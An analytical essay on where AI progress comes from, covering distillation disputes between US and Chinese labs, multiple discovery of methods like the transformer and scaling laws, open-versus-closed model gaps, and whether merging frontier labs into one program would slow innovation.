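Here p is the teacher's probability and q is the student's. Suppose the teacher gives three possible next words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The loss is 0.99, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.90 if the student matched the teacher. Ordinary text shows the student only one of the three words, so the student needs many more examples to learn how likely each one is.

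A company that only pays for access to a competitor's model usually can't see all these probabilities, but it can collect the model's written answers and fine-tune its own model to reproduce them.

Developers often distill their own models to make cheaper ones. DeepSeek, for example, fine-tuned several smaller open models on about 800,000 examples it had prepared using R1. One of these, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family, scored 72.6% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 47.0% for a Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning instead.

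Through distillation, a student model can learn to solve problems the way its teacher does, but the student's developer doesn't find out how the teacher was designed or trained.

### The dispute over Chinese models

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, news reports quoted OpenAI researchers who suspected that the company had trained it on OpenAI's outputs. DeepSeek told the referees of its *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI models. It acknowledged in *DeepSeek-R1* that some web pages in its pretraining data contained answers written by OpenAI models, but said it had not included this text on purpose.

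Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, told Scientific American that one could not be completely sure DeepSeek hadn't used OpenAI's examples. But he thought other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work suggested that DeepSeek's recipe was good enough without them. That is good evidence that copying was unnecessary, though it doesn't prove that none took place.

The accusations grew in February 2026, when Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had collected over 16 million exchanges with Claude in violation of the company's terms. Anthropic also called distillation itself a legitimate method.

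In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI alleged in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* that six companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). The agencies described distillation as the "critical core" of the companies' model development. They alleged, for example, that Moonshot had used large amounts of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

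Some of the dates in the agencies' account of DeepSeek don't fit. The agencies say DeepSeek used 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. At least eight of those models came out after the original R1, so DeepSeek could have used them only for later versions of its models. Two of the eight came out after the period the agencies give, GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek's denial concerned reasoning examples, so it doesn't cover most of the abilities the agencies list for DeepSeek, such as legal work, writing and using software tools. The agencies do say elsewhere that DeepSeek targeted reasoning.

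Whether the word "core" is accurate also depends on the stage of training. Even 10 billion distilled tokens would be less than 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek pretrained V3, but they could matter a great deal in post-training, where DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on only 800,000 examples.

The next day, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce said the accusations had no factual or legal basis, called distillation a common practice and pointed out that American companies had reported distilling Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, 2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to questions from the Associated Press (2026). The ministry's earlier statement on Kimi K3 had also combined a denial with a defense of distillation, as CSET notes in its translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers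 Reporter's Question*.

The ministry is right that Americans distill Chinese models too. Nvidia, for instance, trained its 2025 Llama-Nemotron models partly on solutions generated by DeepSeek's R1. But DeepSeek's license allows this, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models.

Other evidence suggests that distillation is widespread in China. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output. How much this helped is less clear. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

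The dispute may close off another source of information. The three agencies advised American companies to subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers.

### How much do companies keep to themselves?

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, all at MIT, tried to separate the progress that developers share from what each one has to itself. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, published in February 2026, they analyzed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and fitted this formula:

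ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 log₁₀ C + period + company + model

Here y is a model's score, corrected for guessing, and C is its training compute. The period term is the same for all models released around the same time, so it captures shared progress. The company term is the same for all of one developer's models, and the model term is whatever remains.

Each term can be converted into an equivalent amount of compute. The period term is 0.69 higher for the newest models than for the oldest, and ten times the compute adds 0.79. Shared progress was therefore worth:

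10^(0.69/0.79) ≈ 7.5 times the compute

That gain shows how quickly better methods spread in about two years, but compute grew far more. GPT-4.5, the best model in the last period, used about 5,000 times as much as Llama 2 70B, the best in the first. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.5's compute, so they used an outside estimate, but compute was still the main factor when they left such estimates out. Their analysis excludes reasoning models, one of the most important recent innovations.

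Microsoft and Nvidia used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers, and DeepSeek 2.3 times. The same conversion gives about 10 times for OpenAI and 9 times for Anthropic, but both estimates are so uncertain that either company may have had no advantage. Efficiency also varied widely among models from the same company. After the team adjusted for developer and release date, models near the top of the range were still 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom.

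Mertens and colleagues define a company effect to include better datasets, good engineering and teacher models, so it is not necessarily a secret method. Microsoft, for example, trained its small Phi models partly on text generated by OpenAI models.

Nvidia's Minitron 4B shows how distillation can inflate a model's apparent efficiency. It is the smallest model from a major developer in the study to score above 15%, with a listed training compute of 10^21.4 FLOP. Nvidia made it by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and training the result to imitate the original on 94 billion tokens. The listed compute matches the imitation training alone. Training the original on 8 trillion tokens took roughly 300 times as much compute, so much of Minitron's apparent efficiency came from that earlier training.

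### Tracing origins after 2023

Since about 2023, the first organization to publish a method may have developed it later than a more secretive one. In February 2024, for example, Google announced that Gemini 1.5 could take in a million tokens of text at once. Its report credited improvements in architecture, data and software but did not explain them. In 2025, DeepSeek published a method for selecting which tokens to attend to in long texts. Outsiders cannot tell whether Google was already using something similar, so DeepSeek gets the credit.

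Recent credit leans toward organizations that publish their methods, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and the Allen Institute. They deserve credit for making those methods available, even if another organization used them first. But few recent training methods are credited to Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and this is weak evidence that they invented few.

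## Would someone else have found each innovation anyway?

If several organizations could find a method, losing one of them only delays its discovery. Suppose one laboratory discovers how to halve the compute for a training run, and a second would have discovered it six months later. Without the first laboratory, developers would use twice as much compute per run for another six months, or for another ten years if the second laboratory would have taken that long. Nobody can observe this delay directly, but the history of each innovation gives some evidence of how long it would have been.

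### Multiple discovery

Sociologists call a discovery a multiple when two or more people make it independently, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases. According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions exist and does not depend on any single inventor.

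The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961, in a claim quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*. He said that all discoveries are in principle multiples, made independently by more than one person, so the ones that need explaining are those that happened only once. Many of these may have happened only once because others stopped working on them when a rival succeeded. The London Review of Books gives the example of Darwin, whom Alfred Russel Wallace almost beat to the theory of evolution. Henry Cavendish's work is better evidence, because he left many discoveries unpublished and other scientists later made them independently.

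Merton (1963) noted in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that lists of multiple discoveries include the people who succeeded, but not those who worked on the same problem and failed. Nobody therefore knows how many capable people must work on a problem to make its solution likely within a given time. If funders support only one or two groups, the discovery may no longer be inevitable. Merton also argued that a second discovery is often useful, because scientists may overlook the first.

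One objection to the theory is that supposedly identical discoveries are often only similar. In 1959 the historian Thomas Kuhn studied twelve people with a claim to discovering the conservation of energy, and found that they had started from different problems and mostly said different things. The same difficulty arises with the transformer. If Schmidhuber's 1991 network counts as the same discovery, people found the transformer twice, 26 years apart. But that network lacked softmax, so it is better to count it as a related design.

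### The interval between finders

For each innovation, the table shows whether a second group independently reached a similar result and, if so, how much later. It uses the first convincing results rather than the earliest ideas.

| Innovation | First group | Second group | Interval | Independent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling laws (one formula for size and data) | MIT and partners, September 2019 | OpenAI, January 2020 | 4 months | Probably |
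| RLHF for text | Böhm and colleagues, September 2019 | OpenAI, September 2019 | About 2 weeks | Probably, but both built on earlier work |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | GPT-3 users, July 2020 | Google, January 2022 | 18 months | Probably |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning, at large scale | OpenAI, September 2024 | DeepSeek and Moonshot, January 2025 | 4 months | No, both knew about o1 |
| Mixture-of-experts in language models | Google and Jagiellonian University, January 2017 | None known | – | – |
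| Transformer | Google, June 2017 | None known | – | – |

The lack of a known independent discovery is weak evidence that an innovation depended on its inventor. Google published both methods promptly, and after that hardly anyone could work on the problem without already knowing the solution.

Scaling laws are the strongest case of an innovation that someone else would have found anyway. Baidu had found similar power laws in 2017, before either group in the table. OpenAI may have read the MIT paper before finishing its own, but the four months between the papers left little time to plan, run and write up experiments on that scale. Of the three groups, only OpenAI offered a rule for dividing compute between model size and the amount of training text, and DeepMind later corrected that rule. Someone would almost certainly have found the basic regularity within a year or two, but it is less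 certain that anyone would have used it to plan a model as large as GPT-3.

Chain-of-thought prompting is almost as strong a case. The players who used it in 2020 needed only access to GPT-3, though Google's researchers may have heard of the trick informally. The episode also supports Merton's argument about overlooked discoveries, because most researchers took up the method only after Google had named and measured it.

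For RLHF, the near-simultaneous work on summaries by Böhm and colleagues and by OpenAI makes it very likely that someone would have trained a language model on human judgments by about 2020. Their methods were similar, though Böhm and colleagues used ratings and OpenAI used comparisons. It is harder to judge whether someone else would have extended the method from summaries to a general assistant. Anthropic's early assistant is not independent evidence, because the company's founders had learned the method at OpenAI. The 2017 experiments don't provide independent evidence either, because the two laboratories most likely to have duplicated each other's work ran them together.

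There is less evidence for judging mixture-of-experts, because no second team is known to have been close. The idea of running only some of a model's experts had been public since 2013, and researchers at McGill University published small experiments with a related method in 2015. The remaining obstacles were mostly engineering problems. Other companies with large chip clusters could probably have overcome them within a few years, though this is a guess based on the state of the field.

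Noam Shazeer was central to both of Google's innovations and later introduced SwiGLU. According to Merton's theory, others would eventually have made a scientific genius's discoveries, but only as a group and one at a time. Replacing Shazeer might therefore have taken several researchers, and the delays could have added up.

### The transformer's nearest rivals

Several teams in 2016 and 2017 wanted to stop processing text one word at a time. DeepMind published ByteNet, a translation network built from convolutions, in October 2016. Facebook's convolutional system followed in May 2017, a month before the transformer.

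A convolution combines each word with its near neighbors. If each layer covers three words, an output can draw on three words after one layer and 21 after ten. Self-attention lets each output draw on the whole sentence in one layer. Facebook's network otherwise closely resembled the transformer, with position signals, residual connections, and attention from every decoder layer to the source sentence. To arrive at the transformer, Facebook's researchers would have had to replace the convolutions with self-attention, which others had already used on smaller tasks.

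In September 2017, researchers at the University of Technology Sydney and the University of Washington published DiSAN, a network for understanding sentences that used attention without recurrence or convolution. It came out three months after the transformer, too late to be a clear example of independent discovery. But it used a different form of attention, and it suggests that others were pursuing similar ideas.

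Later work shows that translation, at least, did not need self-attention. In 2019, researchers at Cornell and Facebook replaced it with an improved convolution but kept the attention between the two languages. Their model scored 29.7 BLEU on English–German, compared with 29.3 for a well-tuned transformer and 28.4 for the original transformer.

General language models are a harder test. In 2024 Nvidia researchers trained models with 8 billion parameters on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. Models built on Mamba, a recurrent design with no attention, matched or beat the transformer on many tasks but did worse when they had to copy details from the prompt or learn from examples in it. A hybrid with attention in only 7% of its layers beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests. These designs don't show what researchers would have built without the transformer, because their inventors had years of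 experience with it.

Fast, high-quality machine translation would almost certainly have arrived by about 2019 without Google's paper. A network that scales as well as the transformer would probably have appeared within one to three years of when the transformer did, given how close Facebook came, but the only evidence for that range is a set of near misses. Even a short delay could have slowed progress considerably, because in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the older LSTM fell further behind the transformer as compute grew.

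### Rediscovery and imitation

When DeepSeek released R1, four months after o1-preview, it already knew from OpenAI's announcement that the approach worked, so R1 was not a fully independent discovery. Knowing that a problem has a solution changes how much a laboratory is willing to spend on it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls this a "four minute mile" effect and gives another example from biology. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months and with little public information about how it worked.

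However, DeepSeek had earlier work to build on. It had published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1, and it put a preview of its own reasoning model online only ten weeks after o1-preview. DeepMind had trained models by reinforcement learning on final answers in 2022. Outside hints may have influenced even GRPO, because Reuters had reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had a project called Q* that could solve school mathematics problems.

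Most of the method existed outside OpenAI, but OpenAI was the first to decide to scale it up. Another laboratory would very probably have made that decision eventually. A delay of one or two years is plausible, but R1 cannot confirm it because DeepSeek had o1 to follow.

### The gap between open and closed models

A broader measure of how fast developers catch up is how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag for each major open model, from the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score on a combined index of tests to the day the open model's weights became public.

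| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 175 |

The gap grows until the next open release. By December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo 177.

Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average of about three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026, but six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train for public tests, so the private results are probably the better guide. All these figures leave out closed models that laboratories have built but not released.

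A gap of a few months shows how quickly developers can catch up once others have gone first. Moonshot could learn from competitors' papers and models, and possibly from their outputs, and it could see which abilities were achievable. Nathan Lambert of Interconnects described Kimi K3 as good execution on known methods, in contrast to DeepSeek's rapid switch to reasoning models with R1. This evidence doesn't show how long Moonshot would have needed if no one had been ahead of it.

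Moonshot had probably started work on Kimi K3.1 Pro before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, the model it matched. The two models were released 64 days apart, and Epoch AI uses three months as a rough figure for a new training run. The gap is therefore not simply the time it takes to copy one model.

### When the finder holds back

An organization can also delay its own idea by not pursuing it. Google published the transformer in 2017 and had built the chatbots Meena and LaMDA by 2021, but ChatGPT came from OpenAI, more than five years after the transformer paper.

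At a staff meeting in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT came out, Google executives Jeff Dean and Sundar Pichai, the CEO, said the company had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. They worried about answers that sounded right but were badly wrong. Gizmodo noted that smaller companies had much less to lose.

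The worry was reasonable. When Google announced its chatbot Bard in February 2023, an advertisement showed it making a false claim about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

Google may also have had a commercial reason for not releasing a chatbot first. It earns most of its money from advertising, much of it beside search results, and a chatbot that answers questions directly gives users less reason to search and click. Aaron Levie, the head of the software company Box, made this argument in TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot*. Levie was an outsider, so his argument is an inference about Google's incentives, not evidence of what its executives decided.

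Google co-founder Sergey Brin gave a less flattering account in a 2025 talk at Stanford. He said that Google had underinvested after the transformer paper and had been "too scared to bring it to people", while OpenAI "ran with it" (Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin*). Brin had stepped back from daily management in 2019 and was speaking with hindsight. Google also kept building large models throughout those years, so "underinvested" describes its products better than its research.

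Google opened Bard to the public in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release. Google had no reason to accept the risk of a public release until ChatGPT succeeded.

Without OpenAI, someone else would very likely have released a popular chatbot by 2023 or 2024. Meta put BlenderBot 3 online in August 2022, though it did not become popular, and Anthropic had trained an early version of Claude that summer but held it back. At least four companies had chatbots before the end of 2022, and the main uncertainty is when one of them would have released a chatbot good enough to become popular.

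It is less certain that another company would have made OpenAI's bet on scale. The largest published language model had 1.5 billion parameters in February 2019 (OpenAI's GPT-2), 11 billion that October (from Google) and 17 billion in February 2020 (from Microsoft). At that pace, another company would have reached GPT-3's 175 billion in early 2021, less than a year after OpenAI did. But Google and Microsoft were already responding to GPT-2, and each tenfold increase in size required a much larger budget, so without OpenAI the delay could have been several years.

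## Which sources of innovation would a single program lose?

The delay estimates so far assume that one organization is removed while its competitors keep working. A single program would remove several organizations at once by merging rival frontier laboratories or putting them under one direction. The resulting loss depends mainly on who stays outside the program and whether they can still read its findings.

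### What governments have proposed

American proposals often borrow the name of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach advanced AI first, and in February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", as Gibbons (2026) recounts in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. President Trump made the same comparison in November 2025 when he launched the Genesis Mission. The mission gives scientists shared access to government supercomputers, data and AI models, but it did not merge any laboratories.

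By early December 2026, no government had merged its frontier laboratories, and most recent proposals would regulate them as separate companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three US bills, one still a discussion draft, that would create a regulator with the power to block dangerous models. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 21 countries and the European Commission called in September for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body.

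One European plan would add another developer, the European Future AI Lab. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, it will start with over €1 billion and should open in the second quarter of 2027. Calls for state ownership come from commentators such as Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*.

### Three designs

A single program could take at least three forms. One is a merger of the US frontier laboratories, including DeepMind, which counts as one because Alphabet owns it. Universities and foreign developers would keep publishing, and customers could still use the merged laboratory's models.

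Another is a classified US program that also includes researchers from American universities. It would publish nothing and sell no access to its models, though its researchers could still read foreign papers.

The last is an international monopoly. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes one in detail. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The founding members would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, and the US would hold 52% of the votes. Members would ban frontier training outside the project. The project would pay one or more companies to do training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as they would otherwise be. Other countries could have cheap, restricted access to the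 models if they agreed to stop training their own frontier models.

The table applies each design as if it had been in force while researchers developed the six main innovations. "Cut off" means the organization is outside the program and cannot read its work or use its models. "Barred" means the organization may not train frontier models unless its country joins.

| Innovation | Merger of US laboratories | Classified US program | International monopoly |
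|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Absorbed: Google, Facebook. Open: Montreal, Bremen, Toronto | Absorbed: Google, Facebook. Cut off: Montreal, Bremen, Toronto | Absorbed: Google, Facebook. Open: the universities |
| Mixture-of-experts | Absorbed: Google. Open: MIT, Toronto, Jagiellonian, Mistral, DeepSeek | Absorbed: Google, MIT. Cut off: Toronto, Jagiellonian, Mistral, DeepSeek | Absorbed: Google. Open: the universities. Barred: Mistral, DeepSeek |
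| Scaling laws | Absorbed: OpenAI, DeepMind. Open: MIT, Baidu | Absorbed: OpenAI, DeepMind, MIT. Cut off: Baidu | Absorbed: OpenAI, DeepMind. Open: MIT, and Baidu for small runs |
| RLHF | Absorbed: OpenAI, DeepMind. Open: UT Austin, the Paris group | Absorbed: OpenAI, DeepMind, UT Austin. Cut off: the Paris group | Absorbed: OpenAI, DeepMind. Open: the universities |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Absorbed: Google, DeepMind. Open: Oxford, Tokyo, GPT-3 users | Absorbed: Google, DeepMind. Cut off: Oxford, Tokyo, GPT-3 users | Absorbed: Google, DeepMind. Open: Oxford, Tokyo, and users with restricted access |
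| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | Absorbed: OpenAI, Google, DeepMind. Open: Stanford, University College London, DeepSeek, Moonshot | Absorbed: OpenAI, Google, DeepMind, Stanford. Cut off: University College London, DeepSeek, Moonshot | Absorbed: OpenAI, Google, DeepMind. Open: the universities. Barred: DeepSeek, Moonshot |

The merger would leave at least one early source of every idea open, but it would mainly remove competition among the organizations that could afford to test ideas at scale. In 2017, Google and Facebook were developing rival replacements for the recurrent network. OpenAI published a scaling rule in 2020, and DeepMind corrected it in 2022. Someone inside a merged laboratory might have found the same error, but there would have been no competitor who stood to gain by proving the rule wrong.

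A classified program would lose more, and the loss would grow over time, because outsiders could not improve on its work. Zhuiyi's rotary embedding and DeepSeek's small experts both built on designs that Google had published. Users were able to discover that a prompt could draw reasoning steps out of GPT-3 only because OpenAI sold access to the model, and far fewer people would have experimented with a classified version.

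The effect of an international monopoly depends on how much compute counts as frontier training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. By the usual rule of thumb, DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴, so a ban at the European threshold would not have stopped it. To stay a monopoly, the project would have to lower the limit as methods improved. If it halved the limit every eight months, the rate of progress that Ho and colleagues estimated, the limit after five years would be about 5.5 × 10²² FLOP, less than Barnett's estimates for four of DeepSeek's five methods. The ban would at first affect only a few giant runs, but would eventually restrict ordinary research on methods.

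### Five teams or one

Suppose five teams each have a 20% chance of finding an idea, and one team's success or failure tells us nothing about the others'. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

A merged team would need a 67% chance of success to match the separate teams, more than three times the chance each of them has. But the separate teams' advantage shrinks if they try the same things. In the table, teams with the same approach succeed or fail together.

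| Different approaches among the five teams | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| 5 | 67% |
| 4 | 59% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 1 | 20% |

In this model, the outcome depends on the number of approaches. A merged program that kept all five going would do as well as five companies, and five companies with similar plans could do much worse. Some overlap is likely, since rivals read the same papers. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* points out that many possible strategies for attacking a scientific problem are public knowledge.

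The 67% is also the chance that at least one team finds the idea, not that all five have it. If one team finds it and keeps it secret, each of the other four still has only its own 20% chance. A merged program could share the idea with all its researchers at once.

The economist Richard Nelson studied this problem at RAND, a research organization that advised the US Air Force. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959), he favored parallel projects most clearly when the desired advance is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, Scherer (2011) reworks the example of a new fighter aircraft from Nelson's 1961 article on the subject.

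Each prototype costs $10 million, and building any number of them at once takes 20 months. A prototype has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which takes another $50 million and 20 months to complete. A poor design takes another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force completes one aircraft, choosing a good design if it has one.

| Prototypes built at once | Average total cost ($ million) | Average time (months) |
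|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 58.0 |
| 2 | 88.0 | 50.8 |
| 3 | 90.8 | 46.5 |
| 4 | 96.5 | 43.9 |

Two prototypes are cheaper and faster than one. If every month of delay costs the Air Force $1 million, three are best. Nelson concluded that people should be "wary in damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts".

Scherer objects that Nelson left out the option of testing designs one after another. Building at most three prototypes in turn costs only $80.4 million on average, though it takes 65.7 months. Parallel work is worth the extra money when the result is valuable enough to justify paying to get it sooner.

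Many language-model methods meet Nelson's conditions. The first transformer, for example, was a prototype that cost very little compared with a large training run today. GPT-3 did not meet them, because the only way to find out what a model of that size could do was to train one.

In Nelson's example, however, a single customer pays for all the prototypes. The argument supports trying several approaches, which a single program can do if its managers choose to. Scherer warns that the payoff falls when one organization runs parallel trials but favors certain broad approaches over others.

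Separate managements matter more when a good idea looks bad at first. Suppose each management has a 70% chance of rejecting such an idea. A single program would then have a 30% chance of trying it. With five managements judging independently, the chance that at least one tries it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Google's executives held back its chatbots, but OpenAI released one. If the two laboratories had been merged, one management would have made that decision for both.

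### Bureaucracy against pooled compute

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson say that a centralized project would probably be more bureaucratic and that having fewer projects could reduce innovation. They give the point about innovation one sentence and no evidence. They tentatively conclude that centralizing is "probably net bad" because of the danger of concentrating power. They also expect teams inside one project to keep racing each other to some extent, so a merger would not necessarily end all competition.

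Hadshar and Davidson note, however, that combining all Western compute would speed up development. Five equal laboratories that pooled their compute could make their largest run five times as large, but only once. At the same eight-month halving rate, better methods deliver a fivefold gain in about 19 months. By a rough calculation, a merger that halved the pace of new methods would therefore lose its advantage in about three years, and one that slowed them by a quarter would lose it in about six. The advantage would last longer if, as later work suggests, methods have improved more slowly than Ho and colleagues thought.

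Pooling could also reduce duplicated work. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* presents a model in which some duplication is worthwhile because it raises the chance of success, but competing firms may do too much of it. Scherer compared research projects to darts thrown at random at a board with 100 targets. Of 100 throws, about 36 landed on a target that an earlier throw had already hit. Program managers who knew what each team was doing could avoid much of this waste.

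Researchers in a single program would also learn each other's secrets. Now a laboratory may spend months on a method that a competitor has already tried and abandoned, because laboratories don't publish most of these failures.

A larger program could also test ideas whose value appears only at large scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, and the same seems to be true of mixture-of-experts models. A small laboratory might drop such an idea after disappointing small-scale tests.

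But Barnett's catalogue suggests that pooled compute would have done little for many past innovations, since about half needed no more compute to develop than GPT-2 took to train. For those methods, having more people try different things probably mattered more than having a bigger cluster. Small experiments and large training runs can also complement each other. Keller Jordan developed the optimizer Muon on small models, and Moonshot scaled it up. A merger of US laboratories would have left both free to do this, but a classified program might have recruited Jordan, and Moonshot would then have learned nothing about Muon.

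The balance may be shifting toward pooling, though. Barnett found that the compute used for the more demanding methods has been growing much faster than chips have been getting cheaper.

### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project was secret and had one military commander, General Leslie Groves, yet it pursued several solutions to its hardest problem. An atomic bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and in 1942 nobody knew the best way to make enough of either. Scherer reports that the US authorities at first supported five approaches, each expected to cost about $100 million, and took four into production.

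The variety proved useful because early judgments were unreliable. The ranking of the five approaches changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 gas centrifuges were one of the two favorites, but they proved unworkable at the time, and the authorities canceled the production plant 11 months later. Gaseous diffusion, the other favorite, and electromagnetic separation together produced the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb.

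The project also worked on two kinds of bomb. Its Los Alamos laboratory first planned to use a gun to fire one piece of plutonium into another, while a small group under Seth Neddermeyer studied how to compress plutonium with explosives. In 1944 the laboratory found that reactor-made plutonium would start reacting too early in a gun, so it turned to compression, which it used in the Nagasaki bomb. A single program can therefore continue work on an unpopular idea, at least when the goal is urgent and money is plentiful.

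But much of this variety came from outside. Columbia, Berkeley and other universities had begun work on competing approaches before the Army took over in 1942. Another useful method came from the Navy, which the project had largely kept at a distance. Philip Abelson, a Navy physicist, had developed a way to enrich uranium slightly using heat. The project's advisers had passed over this method, but in 1944 Groves had a plant built to prepare uranium for the electromagnetic separators, and he later regretted not starting sooner.

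The managers of the Manhattan Project could list the main ways to make a known product and fund most of them. Nobody could have made such a list for language models in 2016, because few people thought a network built from self-attention could lead to anything beyond better translation.

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, inferred that the research had become secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb. If American AI researchers suddenly stopped publishing, foreign developers would probably infer that their work had become secret too, but they would still have to find the methods themselves.

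### Google Brain and DeepMind

In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out, Google merged two of its own AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind, to pool their researchers and computing power.

DeepMind and Google built separate language models and made opposite choices about how to balance model size against training text. In March 2022 DeepMind published its rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter. A week later Google published PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, or 1.4 per parameter. By DeepMind's rule, PaLM was far too large for its training text. Alphabet had paid for two expensive programs that partly contradicted each other, and DeepMind's work provided the evidence against Google's approach.

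After the merger, Google DeepMind concentrated on one family of models, Gemini. Google released the first version in December 2023. When the largest Gemini model and GPT-4 both got five examples in the prompt, Gemini scored 83.7% on the MMLU exam and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Google also reported a score of 90.0% for Gemini against the same 86.4% for GPT-4, but it had prompted the two models differently. By March 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro led a widely used ranking based on people's votes. The merger did not prevent Google from catching up and may have helped, though Google would have had to spend more on language models anyway because of ChatGPT.

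Google DeepMind continued research on other subjects after the merger. In 2024 it published AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins and other molecules fit together, and its systems reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. That year it also published Griffin, a language model that mixes attention with recurrent layers. The laboratory does not seem to have narrowed to one product, although some of this work began before the merger, and projects that the merger ended are harder to see from outside. The merger did reduce the number of separate large language model programs from two to one.

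Even after Google brought this talent together, OpenAI was first with the next major innovation, reasoning models. Google DeepMind employed many of the people behind AlphaGo and had published early work on reinforcement learning for reasoning. Yet OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and Google's first experimental reasoning model followed in December. Google could respond quickly because OpenAI had shown that the approach worked. If the two companies had been one organization, its managers might have backed the idea even sooner, or they might have given the compute to something else.

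### AI systems as researchers

All these comparisons assume that people do the research. If AI systems could do most of it, a single program might run thousands of automated teams and need outsiders less.

The best evidence that AI systems can direct experiments comes from Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*. They gave a model an AI research problem and let it decide what to test, while a second, fixed model wrote the code and ran the experiments. Each run could use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 GPU. They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each of the eight tasks, and used the best human attempt as the standard. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, typically needing less than half as much computing to reach the same score. A run with the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including pay. Since December 2025,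 the efficiency of the best models on these tasks has doubled about every three months.

This makes each experiment much cheaper to direct, so by Nelson's argument a program should run more of them. It also makes a large pool of compute more valuable, because choosing experiments well multiplies what that compute can achieve.

However, the tasks mostly rewarded good use of existing methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI systems' final submissions and about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs, and it identified none with a structural component new to the literature. The human experts didn't invent anything by this standard either, so the result probably reflects the short tasks more than a limit of AI. Every task also came with its problem already chosen and a clear score. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the older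 Claude Opus 5.0 fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

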